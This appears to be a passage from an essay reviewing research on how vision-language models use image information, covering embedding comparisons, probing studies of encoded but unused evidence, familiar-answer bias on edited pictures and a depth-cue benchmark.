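A model that answers in words can also rank pictures by how well they match a text, as an embedding model does, if the user puts the pictures in the prompt and asks for a ranking. Dutta and Kanungo (2026), in *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, compared the two methods on 1,000 captions from Flickr30k. Each caption came with the right photograph and the 24 others whose captions were most similar to the given caption.

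| System | Method | Right photograph first | Time to rank for 1,000 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | cosine similarity | 80.4% | 0.66 seconds, with vectors ready |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | processes all 25 photographs | 79.6% | 9,415 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | processes all 25 photographs | 78.9% | 6,100 seconds |
| Amazon Nova 2 | cosine similarity | 67.3% | 1.16 seconds, with vectors ready |

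The first three were statistically indistinguishable. Nova ran with a general-purpose setting instead of the one Amazon offers for finding images, which may partly explain its lower score. A caption can fit several of its 25 photographs, so it may be hard for any method to score much above 80 per cent.

The last column overstates the difference in time because the 0.66 seconds leaves out embedding the captions, at about 2 seconds each, and the 5,000 photographs, at about 12,500 seconds in all. Someone who types a new query would wait about 2 seconds for the embedder and 6 to 9 seconds for the other two. The gap widens with the size of the collection. Ranking a million photographs in groups of 25 would take 40,000 prompts per query, or nearly three days at GPT-4.1's speed if the prompts ran one after another.

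Equal accuracy doesn't show that the methods work alike. Gemini Embedding 2 and GPT-4.1 differed on about one query in six. Only Gemini Embedding 2 was right on 88 queries, and only GPT-4.1 was right on 73. But GPT-4.1 and Claude, which used the same method, also differed on 121 queries, so most of the difference may be ordinary variation between models. The test also used captions that describe everyday scenes, which a single vector can represent well.

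*Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) notes that generative models with billions of parameters do worse at plain classification than much smaller encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP. This is odd, because many of the larger models contain one of those encoders.

### Answers that stay in the vectors

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) examined this oddity by giving the same image vectors to a language model and to a simple similarity search. They attached four image encoders in turn to Vicuna, an open language model, without changing the encoders' weights. In the matching tasks, one picture had a marked point and another had four lettered points. The similarity search picked the letter whose square had the highest cosine similarity with the marked point's square. The table gives the results for DINOv2, in per cent.

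| Task | Similarity search | Language model | Language model with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in different light or from another angle | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Same part on two objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Part with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Odd object out of three or four | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On the first three tasks, the language model did no better than guessing, which would get 25 per cent, and it answered about as well with a blank picture. Its answers reflected its biases, such as favouring one letter. Phi-3-V, InternVL and Qwen-VL, whose makers had trained the encoder and the language model together, also mostly did worse than a search over their own image vectors. When Fu and colleagues trained one part of the system at a time on 5,000 examples of a task, training the language model helped most on nearly every task.

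The search program has one advantage in this comparison, because it receives the locations of the five points while the language model has to find the dots and letters itself. Zhang measured how much this matters, using shapes that were identical in both pictures. Comparing the marked regions directly gave the right answer every time. A probe limited to the position where Qwen3-VL-8B produces its answer was right 64 per cent of the time, and the model itself was right 41 per cent of the time. More than half of the 59-point gap between direct comparison and the model therefore came from information that hadn't reached that position.

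Veikherman and colleagues asked a similar question about ordinary photographs, namely whether a model's vectors hold the right answer when it gets an object's colour, material or shape wrong. They applied the output layer to the vectors for the squares showing the object and checked how highly the correct word, such as "red", ranked against the alternatives. A second probe checked whether the model had located the object. By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

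A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so they also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors that contain the evidence. They added noise to the object in each picture and counted how often the probe then found nothing. Suppose it finds nothing in 16 per cent of the original errors and in 70 per cent after the noise is added. If it finds nothing at least 70 per cent of the time when the evidence is missing, then at most 16/70 of the errors, or 23 per cent, lack the evidence, and at least 77 per cent contain it. The actual bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

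They then increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12 per cent of the errors where it hadn't. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors in the first group remained, so attending more to the object often isn't enough. *Seeing but Not Believing* also reports that models often attend to the right part of a picture while giving a wrong answer.

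The gap is larger on geometry. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) tested models on pictures of red and blue dots in which one set was a shifted, rotated or enlarged copy of the other. One question was which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 47 to 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about rotation. Probes on the vectors at the answer position distinguished left from right with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but left and right are among the easier cases. For rotation, probes on the image encoders reached only 57 to 78 per cent, so some of the failure probably begins in the encoders.

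*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an even wider gap on rendered scenes where an object's height in the picture is a misleading cue to its distance. A readout of a Qwen model's vectors picked the closer object 99.0 per cent of the time, but the model's answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time.

After training on 1,000 examples, the open models in Gazak and colleagues' study answered about as well as the best commercial models. Nearly all of the gain came from changes to the language model's early and middle layers, and training the late layers alone produced almost no gain. The image encoder's probe scores barely changed. But training on one coordinate system gave no improvement on the other, so the models had learned how to answer for one kind of picture rather than a general skill. *DepthLM* similarly found that ordinary training on text answers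 let vision-language models estimate distances accurately, with no change to their design.

These findings fit with Takishita and colleagues' evidence that a language model can repair weak image vectors. A model can rebuild a word in the vectors, as theirs did with "ear", and still fail to turn information in the vectors into an answer, as Fu and colleagues' models did.

Calling information "encoded but unused" can still overstate what a model has available. Zhang removed the component of Qwen3-VL-8B's vectors from which the probe had read the answer, then restored it and made it up to four times stronger. Neither change moved accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The probe had found a trace of the comparison that the model doesn't use to reach its answer, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model was about to give the answer the probe read.

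### Agreement without shared reasoning

Language models can represent a problem in much the same way and still process it towards different answers, which suggests that the arrangement of vectors does not determine the answer. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 16 text-only models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average similarity between models, measured with CKA, was 0.875 in the layers before a model's eventual success or failure became readable and 0.274 in the layers after that.

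The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). If models converge because they are all approaching the truth, we would expect the reverse. Mathematics problems did follow the expected pattern, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get them right than wrong.

Some of this evidence is weak. Networks with random weights scored higher on CKA than trained ones, 0.864 against 0.612, so a high score before the decision may reflect the networks' design more than anything they learned. The study also claims that models share information about whether they will be right but don't use it, since removing that information changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. But the probe for that information was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome, so there may have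 been very little information to use. The fall in similarity after the decision is more convincing, because it appeared in nearly every pair of models.

### Three-legged ostriches

One test of the approximate-retrieval view is how models handle unusual pictures. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich and the same ostrich edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered questions such as how many legs the animal had, and was right about 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it was right about the normal picture, it gave the same answer for the edited one. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models likewise give the familiar answer to a well-known visual illusion even when the picture has been altered to make that answer wrong.

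However, the model does more than match the picture to "ostrich" and return "2". It had information about the third leg, but this hardly affected its output. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar count, a probe on its middle layers assigned the edited count a probability above 50 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also ran a version of the test that the use view requires. While the model processed the normal picture, they replaced its vector at the final position with the one from the edited picture, one layer at a time. In the middle layers this had almost no effect. At layer 27 of 36, the shift towards the edited count more than tripled, and nearly all of the increase came from that layer's attention step. Even at the last layer, the swap multiplied the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by only about 1.35.

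Most of these experiments used small open models, because researchers need the weights to examine the vectors. Larger commercial models do much better on the tests that have been run on both. On Gazak and colleagues' dot test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.6 per cent, GPT-5.4 81.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 77.2. Untrained people scored 84 to 94 per cent.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests newer models on computer-made scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. In one scene, the model must judge whether a pink cube would fit between two other objects. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap only 60, but the cube is much nearer the camera and would fit easily. The benchmark has five such relations, and for each one, judging by the flat picture alone gives the right answer to exactly half of the questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers at low reasoning effort on scenes of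 medium difficulty.

| Model | Flat picture gives the right answer | Flat picture misleads | Coordinates and definitions instead of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96 | 75 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 61 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94 | 69 | 99.5 |

Some of the misleading questions are hard for other reasons, such as a third object hiding the point of contact. Excluding the two relations most affected by this shrinks the gap to between 12 and 27 points. The clearest case is whether an object fits through an opening, where GPT-5.5 got 33 per cent of the misleading questions right, and 57 per cent with high reasoning effort.

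The models follow a shortcut that usually works. In randomly arranged scenes, the flat picture gives the right answer for most relations at least 82 per cent of the time. The retrieval view predicts this pattern. But retrieving stored answers can't easily explain the last column, because a program had just generated the scenes and no training text could contain their coordinates. The models had to apply a definition to new numbers, and they did so almost perfectly.

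Opus 5.5 also partly recovered the layout from the picture alone. When Dan asked the models to draw each scene from above, Opus 5.5's maps corrected about 60 per cent of the picture's distortion of depth, which is close to what psychologists have measured in people looking at real scenes. GPT-5.5's maps were close to copies of the flat picture.

A defender of the retrieval view could reply that the models retrieve a general method and then apply it. But retrieval would then include any use of learned patterns, including most of what people do with a rule from school, and no experiment could count against the view. The narrower claim that answers come from similar past cases explains the ostrich example well but the coordinate example poorly.
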